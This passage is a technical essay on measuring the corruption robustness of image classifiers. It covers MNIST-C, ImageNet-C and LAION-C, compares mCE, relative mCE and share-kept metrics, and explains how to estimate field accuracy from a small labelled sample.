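Mu and Gilmer measured how much training on an alteration changes a network's score on it. They trained their plain network further on 30 of their 31 candidate corruptions, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the others. In a separate run, they trained it on all 31.

According to the text of their paper, average accuracy on the omitted corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, while training on all 31 gave 98.0%. The averages in their table are 91.21%, 92.58% and 97.60%, but these include the undamaged digits as a sixteenth test. Without those digits, the averages for the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C are 90.7%, 92.2% and 97.5%, which still don't match the text exactly but lead to the same conclusion.

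The small average gain hides large changes in both directions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the corruptions that changed most.

| Tested corruption | Original digits only | All other corruptions | All 31 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 |
| Canny edges | 67.2 | 74.0 | 95.7 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 |
| Stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 |
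| Average of the 15 | 90.7 | 92.2 | 97.5 |

Translation alone accounts for more than the whole gain, since accuracy on the other 14 corruptions fell by an average of 0.6 points. Translation may have benefited because shearing, rotating and scaling a digit also move its strokes away from their usual places. However, resemblance to one of the 31 corruptions is not always enough. Accuracy on stripe, which inverts a band of the image, fell by 16 points even though one of the 31 inverts the whole image.

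A network that scores 98% on MNIST-C after training on its corruptions has learned those corruptions. On a corruption it has not seen, 92% is a better estimate of its accuracy, which could be much lower.

### Augmentations that resemble the test

Most researchers avoid training on the exact test corruptions, but they do use augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to give the network more varied examples. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that augmentation can make much of the test familiar to the network. One common method overlays shifted copies of an image, and the result looks rather like motion blur. Networks trained this way did much better on motion blur, although they had not been trained on it.

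To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues recorded how each alteration changes the internal values of a trained network. They took the distance between a test corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. The closest sample matters more than the average one because networks learn from rare examples. In one experiment, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of that noise remained in the training mixture.

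They then built an alternative to ImageNet-C. From 30 new corruptions, they chose the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C and set the severities so that a network with standard training would make about the same number of errors on both sets. The table gives the error rates of ResNet-50 in percent and the gain over standard training in percentage points.

| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new set | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new set |
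|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new set AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, so it prepares a network for the noise in ImageNet-C but for little else. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

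Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some types of corruption for the final test, as one does with images. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for tuning are unsuitable for checking generalisation because they resemble the 15 main ones.

### LAION-C and training data from the web

In 2021, a researcher could still look up which augmentations a network had trained on. This is harder for networks trained on hundreds of millions of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that such collections already contain blur, noise and JPEG damage, so ImageNet-C no longer tests these networks on anything new. They searched LAION-400M, a set of captioned web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar images rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar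 ones.

Their replacement has six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five intensities. They sorted 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and used 273 validation images from each broad class. Applying every distortion at every intensity gives about 131,000 altered images.

Li, Klein and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that these images are less familiar. The first is the search itself. The second is that networks do worse on them than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but this is partly by design, since the researchers set the strongest intensity so that either people or a particular network could only guess. The third, and most independent, is a Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of the internal values that a network computes for two sets of images. The distance from the LAION images was about 70 for LAION-C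 and about 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from the training data, but it doesn't measure how many blurred or noisy images those data contain, or how much the networks learned from them.

The researchers tested 58 vision models, along with the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Nineteen people also classified 600 altered images each, 11,400 in all, in a darkened laboratory. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds, had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and earned a bonus for good results. The practice images had different distortions so that participants would not learn the test distortions in advance.

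The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G is the model with the best overall score.

| Distortion | What it does | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other photographs of similar colour | 48.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short coloured lines | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions and colour channels sideways | 70.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
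| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 97.2 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average | | 67.5 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers, though people did far better than models a few years earlier. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both higher than the average person's score.

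EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, the best people average 64.0% and EVA-G averages 57.7%, though another model in the same family roughly equals the best people on vertical lines and glitched images. The "best person" score of 55.2% combines the best results of different people, each chosen from a group of about six, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions.

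### Whether LAION-C passes the label check

The stickers and shapes show how the two checks can conflict. The distortion is certainly unfamiliar, but at high intensity the image no longer shows what the label names. Stickers cover 66% of the object on average at the lowest intensity and 92% at the highest. Li, Klein and colleagues acknowledge that little or no useful information about the object is then left, and that models probably use what remains of the background. A model that answers "boat" because of a strip of water is marked correct without having recognised a boat.

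To test whether the images still contain enough information, they trained one large model further on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose to between 80.6% and 97.8% on five of them and to 67.4% on stickers. For shapes and stickers, the size of the improvement is uncertain because two tables in the paper give widely different accuracies for the model before this training. At the strongest intensity, it reached 90.0% on vertical lines but only 14.3% on stickers, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Since even a model trained on exactly these stickers misclassifies most of the hardest images, errors on them are no evidence of poor generalisation.

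This kind of training is a useful check when human trials are too expensive. However, it shows only that some pattern in the pixels still predicts the label, not whether people can still recognise the object, which a human trial would show.

People and models also make their mistakes on different images. Li, Klein and colleagues measured this by error consistency,

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

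where p<sub>o</sub> is the share of images that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If both are right 60% of the time, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Agreement on 66% of the images would then give a κ of about 0.3. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45, so a model with human-level accuracy can still fail on many images that people find easy.

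*GestaltBench* (November 2026) gives a further reason not to generalise from LAION-C to human-level vision. It tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole figure, with free answers instead of 16 choices. On the same 60 images, GPT-5.5 got 18.3% right, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3%, Qwen3.7-Plus 30.0% and people 66.7%. Only two people answered that set, but the average over all participants and images was almost the same, at 66.4%. The lead again depends on the task, as the best model scored 88.2% on one group of images and people scored 71.4%. Of the 120 images, 13 were not solved by any participant, and their labels most need checking.

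### Known and unfamiliar conditions

A company whose cameras produce blurred pictures at night needs a network that can recognize what is in them, and may not care whether the network was trained on blurred images. For this purpose, training on blur is sensible and ImageNet-C is still a usable test. The requirement set by Hu and colleagues likewise treats the network as a black box, regardless of how it was trained.

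Altered images can be useful even when the corruptions are familiar. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied nine standard corruptions to 1,000 photographs and recorded how 44 classifiers responded. They wanted to predict which images a classifier would get wrong after the images were shown on a screen or printed, then photographed again. For each classifier, they took the images it had originally got right and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under corruption. Under mild conditions, the 20% with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures with a screen and 45% with prints, compared with 58% and 36% when images were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the unaltered version.

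If engineers can't list every fault that a camera may develop, they want evidence that a network can handle damage that was absent from its training data. Li, Klein and colleagues offer the new distortions in LAION-C as a stand-in for such unforeseen faults. But they don't show that performance on mosaics and stickers predicts performance with, say, a failing sensor, and they chose these distortions precisely because they hardly ever occur. LAION-C also ranks models in a broadly similar order to ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, which means that the same model scores higher on both tests in roughly five out of six pairs.

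The purpose of the test determines what the tester has to keep out of training. A tester measuring performance in night-time blur may train the network on blurred images, but not on the test photographs, and should match the strength of the blur to the company's cameras. A tester measuring generalisation has to keep the whole type of alteration, and anything that closely resembles it, out of training, and cannot let the network adapt during the test. *Back to Source* (2026), for example, uses the LAION-C distortions to test methods that let a network adjust to new images as they arrive. This is a reasonable test of adaptation, but not of generalisation, because the network learns from the distortions during the test.

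A new distortion also remains unseen only until developers train on it. The program that generates the LAION-C images is public, and its makers ask others not to train on the images except for analysis. If a supplier doesn't disclose its training data, a buyer can still measure how well the network handles blur, but can't tell whether the result comes from generalisation or from training on blurred images.

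## Turning accuracies into a robustness score

Testing a network on ImageNet-C gives 75 accuracies, plus one for the original images. To compare networks, researchers reduce these to a single robustness score. They use several such scores, which can rank the same two networks in opposite orders.

### The formulas

In the table, A<sub>clean</sub> is clean accuracy and A<sub>shift</sub> is accuracy on the shifted test set.

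| Score | Formula | Range | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | A<sub>shift</sub> | 0 to 100% | Higher |
| Accuracy drop | A<sub>clean</sub> − A<sub>shift</sub> | At most A<sub>clean</sub>; negative if the shift helps | Lower |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | A<sub>shift</sub> / A<sub>clean</sub> | From 0; above 100% if the shift helps | Higher |
| Mean corruption error (mCE) | Average of CE<sub>c</sub> over all corruptions | 0 to about 129% on ImageNet-C | Lower |
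| Relative mCE | Average of relative CE<sub>c</sub> over all corruptions | 100% for AlexNet; negative if the corruptions help | Lower |

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the last two for ImageNet-C. Both use the error rate E, which is 100% minus accuracy. For a corruption c with severities s from 1 to 5,

CE<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> E<sub>s,c</sub> / Σ<sub>s</sub> E<sub>s,c</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup>

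relative CE<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>s</sub> (E<sub>s,c</sub> − E<sub>clean</sub>) / Σ<sub>s</sub> (E<sub>s,c</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup> − E<sub>clean</sub><sup>AlexNet</sup>)

The first formula divides a network's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same images. The second divides the increase in errors by AlexNet's increase. Dividing by AlexNet's results adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. For example, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of images with changed brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. Because AlexNet makes so many errors, a network that is wrong on every image has an mCE of only about 129%.

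*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) calls the share kept "relative performance under corruption" (rPC). *MSC-Bench* (2025), which tests driving systems with several sensors, calls it the "Resilience Score". *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) also uses the abbreviation rPC, but for corrupted error divided by clean error, so a lower value is better there. The share kept requires a score with a meaningful zero, which rules out 1 − MSE.

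### Two networks, opposite rankings

Suppose a corruption lowers network A's accuracy from 80% to 60% and network B's from 60% to 48%. Calculating the corruption errors also requires AlexNet's error, so suppose it rises from 43.5% on the original images to 56.5%, as it does when their brightness is changed.

| Score | Network A | Network B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | 60% | 48% | A |
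| Accuracy drop | 20 points | 12 points | B |
| Share kept | 75% | 80% | B |
| Corruption error | 40 / 56.5 = 71% | 52 / 56.5 = 92% | A |
| Relative corruption error | 20 / 13 = 154% | 12 / 13 = 92% | B |

For a single corruption, the corruption error always ranks networks in the same order as shifted accuracy, and the relative corruption error ranks them in the same order as the drop, because each network's figure is divided by the same number. The drop and the share of accuracy kept can also rank networks differently. A network that falls from 90% to 75% loses more points than network B (15 against 12) but keeps a larger share of its accuracy (83% against 80%).

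Someone choosing a network for a camera should use shifted accuracy. A is right more often than B on both the original and the corrupted images, so B's smaller drop is no reason to choose it. The drop is useful after a network is installed, when an engineer has to decide whether a fix is worth its price. If the corruption is dirt on the lens, cleaning it would give A 20 more correct answers per 100 images, but B only 12 more.

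The share of its clean score that a network keeps under corruption helps compare tasks of different difficulty. Michaelis and colleagues found that one object detector kept 60% of its score on the fairly simple photographs of PASCAL VOC but only 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes, which contain many small objects. The mCE is useful for ranking many networks on the same set of corruptions. Relative mCE shows whether a new method reduces the damage from corruption or merely raises accuracy everywhere.

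The disagreement also occurs with real systems. Michaelis and colleagues measured average precision, a detection score lowered by both missed objects and false alarms, on the COCO photographs and on 75 corrupted versions of them.

| Detector | Clean score | Mean corrupted score | Drop | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
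| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |

The second detector scores higher than the first on corrupted images, but its score drops more, and it keeps the same share of its clean score. The third uses a larger network. Its score drops by almost the same amount as the first detector's, but it keeps a larger share because its clean score is higher. Whether the larger network counts as more robust or only more accurate therefore depends on which measure is used. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by the mean corrupted score but also require submitters to report the clean score and the share kept, so readers can calculate the drop.

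### Progress from AlexNet to ResNet

On ImageNet-C, several years of progress looked different depending on which of the two corruption errors is the measure. The table shows Hendrycks and Dietterich's results for networks trained only on clean images.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
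| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks were more accurate on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate on all images, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

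This conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy lost. Multiplying the published corruption errors by AlexNet's error rates gives the average accuracies on corrupted images, about 21% for AlexNet and 39% for ResNet-50. AlexNet loses about 35 points and ResNet-50 about 37, which agrees with the relative mCE. But ResNet-50 keeps 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, so robustness improved considerably by that measure. AlexNet also had fewer points to lose because its clean accuracy was only 56.5%.

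The small rise in relative mCE also comes from two of the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scores 146% on elastic transformation and 132% on JPEG compression, and without these two its average would be just under 100%. These corruptions raise AlexNet's error by only 21 and 17 points, compared with 49 for impulse noise. Because ResNet-50's increase is divided by AlexNet's, each point ResNet-50 loses on these two corruptions counts more than twice as much as a point lost to impulse noise.

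The results for the later networks are clearer. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE and a lower relative mCE, so its advantage on corrupted images can't come from better clean accuracy.

### The choice of reference network

Replacing AlexNet with another baseline doesn't change how networks rank on a single corruption, but it can change how they rank on the average across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's statement that any baseline will do is therefore true only for a single corruption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that network D misclassifies 20% of images under blur and 60% under noise, while network E misclassifies 32% and 40%.

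| Reference network's errors (blur, noise) | mCE of D | mCE of E | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 80% | 62.5% | 65% | D |
| 50%, 50% | 80% | 72% | E |

The first reference makes few errors under blur, so each error under blur counts double, which favours D. The second reference weights both corruptions equally.

This problem also arises in measuring the speed of computers. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article on summarising such measurements, recommends the geometric mean for results that have been divided by a reference. For two corruptions, this is the square root of the product of the two ratios. Changing the reference then multiplies every network's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same (D would always come first here). But halving an error rate of 2% lowers the geometric mean as much as halving one of 80%, although the second prevents forty times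 as many errors. The geometric mean is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes a network will make in use.

Recent papers often replace AlexNet as the reference model. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses a ResNet-18 and averages over 19 corruptions of small photographs. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with 49 alterations. They used the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each of two sets of questions as the reference for that set, so the two references differ. All these scores are called mCE, but they can't be compared from one paper to another.

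### What an average hides

A few corruptions can strongly affect an average, as they do on MNIST-C. Mu and Gilmer's plain network averages 90.68% over the 15 corruptions (91.21% with the undamaged digits included), and translation and Canny edges account for about 58% of all the points it loses. The average over the other 13 is 95.1%, and the median over all 15 is 94.0%. The network loses about eight points on average, but fewer than six under ten of the corruptions and 43 under one.

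Relative mCE can be even more sensitive to a single corruption. Mu and Gilmer used their plain network as the reference, and report these results for two of the other models:

| Model | Mean accuracy, including undamaged digits | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Model of Schott and colleagues | 82.46% | 234% |
| Network trained against GAN-generated changes | 81.14% | 497% |

The two models differ by only 1.3 points in mean accuracy but by a factor of two in relative mCE. Almost all of the gap in relative mCE comes from brightness. The plain network loses 1.9 points under that corruption and the GAN-trained network loses 67.9. The GAN-trained network's relative corruption error for brightness is therefore 67.9 / 1.9, or about 3,570%, which is nearly half of its total across all corruptions.

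The model of Schott and colleagues has an equally serious weakness under stripe, where it loses 74.6 points. The plain network loses 7.75 points there, so the ratio is only 963%. Without brightness, the two models would score 247% and 277%. The large gap between their published scores therefore mainly reflects how little brightness affects the plain network, rather than a large difference in robustness.

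Averages also hide rare but large losses. Saxena and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-30B on MMBench, a general set of questions about pictures, and it answered 90.7% correctly with the original images. Across 133 combinations of alteration and severity, its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on average, but by 29.4 points in the worst case. In five of the combinations, it lost more than a tenth of its original accuracy. Saxena and colleagues recommend using worst-case losses to judge the risk in use and mCE to rank models. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) likewise treats mCE and relative mCE as scores for comparing methods, not as descriptions of the worst case.

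A higher severity level is not always harder, although averaging over severities assumes that it is. On MMBench, mild glass blur lowered the accuracy of nine models by 8.1 points on average, more than strong glass blur did. The strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6 points.

A median is less sensitive than an average to one extreme result. *RobustSpring* (2025), a test of models that estimate motion and depth from images, compares rankings by average, by median and by a voting method that compares models in pairs. The ranking by average differs most from the other two. However, a median can hide a catastrophic failure. The plain network's median on MNIST-C would be the same if its accuracy under translation were zero. A robustness score should therefore include the lowest accuracy alongside the average or median.

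### Models that are close to guessing

Pathak and colleagues found, when they tested low-resolution images, that the share kept can be misleadingly high for a model that does no better than guessing. One version of the model ALBEF classified 2.7% of the aircraft photographs correctly at full resolution and 1%, the same as guessing, at 16 pixels. Its share kept is therefore 1 / 2.7 = 37%, among the highest on that dataset.

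The drop has the same flaw, since this model loses only 1.7 points. A network that guesses on every image has a drop of zero and a relative mCE of 0%, which is better than the score of any network in the ImageNet-C table.

Pathak and colleagues correct the share kept by reducing it for models whose clean accuracy is close to chance:

corrected share = (A<sub>shift</sub> / A<sub>clean</sub>) · (1 − e<sup>−α(A<sub>clean</sub> − A<sub>chance</sub>)²</sup>)

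The accuracies are fractions between 0 and 1, and A<sub>chance</sub> is 1 divided by the number of classes. For a model well above chance, the second factor is almost 1, so the share hardly changes. For ALBEF, the second factor is 0.056, so the score falls from 37% to 2%.

The constant α determines how far above chance a model must be to receive its full score. Pathak and colleagues set it to 200, as a middle value between 100 and 500. The choice makes little difference for ALBEF, which would score between 1% and 5% over that range. It matters more for a weak but useful model. If such a model classified 11% of the aircraft correctly and kept half of that accuracy, it would score 32% with α = 100, 43% with α = 200 and 50% with α = 500.

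The correction also considers only clean accuracy, so it misses a good model that falls to chance. One of the adversarially trained MNIST networks fell from 98.45% to 10.36% under brightness, where guessing gives 10%. Its share kept is 10.5%, and the corrected share is the same. Subtracting chance from both accuracies solves this without a constant:

(A<sub>shift</sub> − A<sub>chance</sub>) / (A<sub>clean</sub> − A<sub>chance</sub>)

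The MNIST network then scores 0.4% and ALBEF 0%.

Saxena and colleagues use a similar idea for vision-language models, which can answer some questions from the text alone. They measure accuracy without the image and divide the drop by the gain that the image brings:

relative corruption error = (A<sub>clean</sub> − A<sub>shift</sub>) / (A<sub>clean</sub> − A<sub>no image</sub>)

A value of 100% means that the corrupted image is no more use than no image. (Despite the name, this is not the relative corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich.)

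Dividing by a small gain makes the result unstable. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the image raises the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B by only 7.1 points. Saxena and colleagues used 532 questions, so one changed answer moves the score for one alteration by 2.6 points. The model's average score is −6.8%, which would mean that corruption helps it, while the larger Qwen3-VL-30B scores 12.1%. But with altered images, the larger model answers about 38.6% of the questions correctly and the smaller one 32.0%, and these accuracies matter more to anyone choosing between them.

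### Weighting by frequency and cost

Weighting all corruptions and severities equally implies that they are equally common and that errors under each are equally serious. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) make this objection to both corruption errors in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, which covers 53 studies. They suggest using data recorded with the images, such as time and place, to estimate how often each condition occurs.

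The choice of corruptions also weights the average score, even if unintentionally. Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise and four are types of blur, so noise and blur make up almost half of the average. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) points out that researchers usually choose corruptions arbitrarily. It proposes measuring how closely networks' robustness to one corruption follows their robustness to another, to reveal when a benchmark counts nearly the same ability several times.

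Pathak and colleagues encountered this problem when averaging across datasets. They ranked 66 models by the average share of accuracy kept, and this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the ranking on ImageNet but only 0.26 with the ranking on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. They then used a computer to adjust the datasets' weights so that the overall ranking would represent EuroSAT better, and the correlation with EuroSAT rose to 0.49. These weights make the ranking more representative of the chosen datasets, but they don't reflect how often a user has to classify satellite images.

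How often a model encounters a given corruption depends heavily on where it is used. Michaelis and colleagues found 13 foggy images in the validation set of BDD100K, a collection of road scenes. According to *Robust Onion* (2026), that set has 10,000 images, so 0.13% are foggy. In *Inland Waterway Object Detection in Multi-environment* (2025), the share is 42.1%, because fog is common on such waterways. People selected the images in both collections, so these shares are only rough estimates of how often fog occurs. Even so, giving fog a weight of one fifteenth (6.7%) in the score would be far too much for the roads and far too little for the waterways.

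If w<sub>k</sub> is the share of images taken under condition k, including undamaged images, and A<sub>k</sub> is the accuracy under that condition, then

operational accuracy = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> · A<sub>k</sub>

The frequency of corrupted images does not affect the choice between networks A and B. If a share q of the images is corrupted, A's accuracy is 80 − 20q percent and B's is 60 − 12q percent, so A is ahead by at least 12 points for any q.

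When two networks are each better under a different condition, their ranking depends on how often each condition occurs. VGG-19 classifies 72.4% of the original ImageNet photographs correctly and ResNet-18 69.8%. On pixelated photographs, averaged over the five severities, the published corruption errors imply accuracies of about 26.8% for VGG-19 and about 42.6% for ResNet-18. For a service that receives only undamaged and pixelated photographs, VGG-19 is more accurate overall if a small enough share are pixelated, and ResNet-18 is more accurate if the share is larger.

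| Share of photographs that are pixelated | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
| 5% | 70.1% | 68.4% |
| 14% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 30% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

ResNet-18 has the better mCE and relative mCE, but it is the better choice for this service only if more than about one photograph in seven is pixelated. Neither score shows this, because mCE leaves out the undamaged images and relative mCE uses them only as a baseline.

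Costs enter in the same way. If an error under condition k costs c<sub>k</sub>, the expected cost per image is

Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> · c<sub>k</sub> · (1 − A<sub>k</sub>)

with the accuracies again as fractions. If 2% of the photographs are pixelated and all errors cost the same, VGG-19 is cheaper. ResNet-18 becomes cheaper once an error on a pixelated photograph costs more than about eight times as much as an error on an undamaged one.

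The calculation still gives the five severities of pixelation equal weight, although a real service might receive mostly mild cases. Correcting this requires the accuracy at each severity, which users can't recover from an mCE or an average over severities. If testers publish these accuracies along with the clean accuracy, users can weight them by how often each condition occurs in their own setting and how serious errors are there.

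## Estimating accuracy in the field from few labels

A direct way to estimate operational accuracy is to collect images where the network will be used and label some of them. Suppose a company has 20,000 unlabelled photographs from its own cameras and enough money to label a few hundred. It has to decide which ones to label and how far to trust the resulting estimate.

### The error of a random sample

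The simplest method is to label n images chosen at random and take the share p that the network gets right. The standard error, which is the typical distance between this estimate and the accuracy on all 20,000 images, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

On the low-resolution ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 68.8%. With 180 labels, the largest sample in the main experiments of Li and colleagues, the standard error is

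√(0.688 × 0.312 / 180) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. A tester whose sample gave exactly 68.8% could say only that the accuracy is probably between 62% and 76%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) tested a digit classifier with an accuracy of 99.05%, and 18 of 30 small random samples contained no errors. For such a sample, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the estimate is exact. If a sample of n labelled inputs contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 labels.

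The standard error also covers only the random variation in which images are drawn from the pool. If all 20,000 photographs date from June, labeling every one of them will not show how well the network performs in snow. And 180 video frames from one minute of driving provide much less information than 180 frames drawn from the whole pool.

For a steering network, the standard error of the MSE is the standard deviation of the squared errors divided by √n. Steering labels are usually easy to collect because the car can record the angle that a human driver applies.

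### How many labels it takes to detect a drop

If a tester measured ResNet-50's accuracies of 75.9% and 68.8% on separate random samples of 180 original and 180 low-resolution photographs, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.759 × 0.241 / 180 + 0.688 × 0.312 / 180) = 0.047

The drop of 7.1 points is only about 1.5 times this standard error. A test at the usual 5% level would detect it about one time in three. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of images needed is

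n = 7.85 · V / d²

where d is the drop (0.071) and V is the sum of the p(1 − p) terms for the two samples (0.398). This gives about 620 images per sample.

The tester can manage with fewer. Clean accuracy is often already known from a large test set, so only the field sample adds much error. If both versions of each image exist, as in an altered test set, the tester can also run the network on the same images before and after the alteration. Images with the same result in both versions then cancel out. If a share b of the images changes from right to wrong and a share c from wrong to right, V becomes

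b + c − (b − c)²

| Comparison | Images to label |
|---|---|
| Two separate random samples | 1,240 |
| One low-resolution sample, with clean accuracy already known | 330 |
| The same images before and after, if b = 12.1% and c = 5% (invented) | 260 |

A photograph from the field has no undamaged version, so this paired comparison is rarely possible in the field unless the company mounts the old and new cameras side by side. The same formula also applies to two networks tested on the same field photographs, where b is the share that only the first network gets right and c is the share that only the second gets right. A company choosing between networks should therefore test them on the same images.

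### Dividing the pool by confidence

A tester can also reduce the error by choosing the images more cleverly. Let H be 1 if the network classifies an image correctly and 0 if not, and let Z be something the tester knows about the image before anyone labels it. The law of total variance splits the variance of H into two parts:

Var(H) = E[Var(H|Z)] + Var(E[H|Z])

The first part is the variation among images with the same Z, and the second is the variation in accuracy between groups with different Z. Stratified sampling removes the second part because it fixes the number of images taken from each group, which would otherwise vary by chance.

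Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is right on 95% of one half of the pool and 45% of the other half. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and the variance of H is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference between the halves accounts for 0.0625 of this variance. Labeling equally many images from each half removes that part and leaves 0.1475, so 70 labels chosen this way estimate the accuracy about as precisely as 100 labels chosen at random from the whole pool.

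The network's confidence, the probability it gives to its predicted class, is an obvious choice for Z. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) had already studied sampling by classifier score. Li and colleagues divided the pool into the 80% of images with the highest confidence, the next 10% and the lowest 10%. They took 20%, 40% and 40% of their labels from these groups, because they expected most errors among the less confident predictions. They then weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the pool to correct for the uneven sampling.

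A sampling method's variance ratio is the variance of its accuracy estimates divided by that of random sampling with the same number of labels. A ratio of 0.5 means the method needs half as many labels for the same precision. On the original MNIST digits, sampling by confidence had ratios between 0.198 and 0.379. For the networks trained with swapped labels, its ratios were between 2.92 and 3.84, so it needed about three to four times as many labels as random sampling.

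The choice of group sizes causes most of this failure. A network that learned to call every 8 a 0 does so confidently, so its errors are no longer concentrated in the low-confidence groups. The estimate for 80% of the pool then depends on only 20% of the labels. The table shows the variance ratios calculated with the formula for stratified sampling. The first column of ratios assumes that a network has 98.7% accuracy, as LeNet-5 does, and that all its errors are in the least confident tenth.

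| Share of labels for the three groups | Errors all in the least confident tenth | Errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% (Li and colleagues) | 0.22 | 3.25 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0.35 | 1.36 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% (proportional) | 0.88 | 1.00 |

For LeNet-5, Li and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.198 without a fault and about 3 after the label swaps, close to the two ratios in the first row. Proportional sampling is safe but saves few labels when errors are rare. Saving many labels requires trusting the network's confidence, which testers have the least reason to do when they suspect a shift.

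### Matching the network's internal activations

Li and colleagues therefore proposed a different Z, the outputs of the last hidden layer. They argue that these outputs remain more stable than the final predictions when the data shift. Engineers who adapt a network to a new task often keep the hidden layers and retrain only the final one. Steering networks also have a last hidden layer, although they give no confidence values.

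The difficulty is the number of possible groups. If the tester divides each neuron's range into 20 sections, just ten neurons give more than ten trillion combinations, and almost every image has a combination of its own. Li and colleagues treat the neurons as independent and try to match the pool one neuron at a time:

1. Run the network on the whole pool and record, for each neuron, the share of images in each of the 20 sections.
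2. Choose 30 images at random as the start of the sample.
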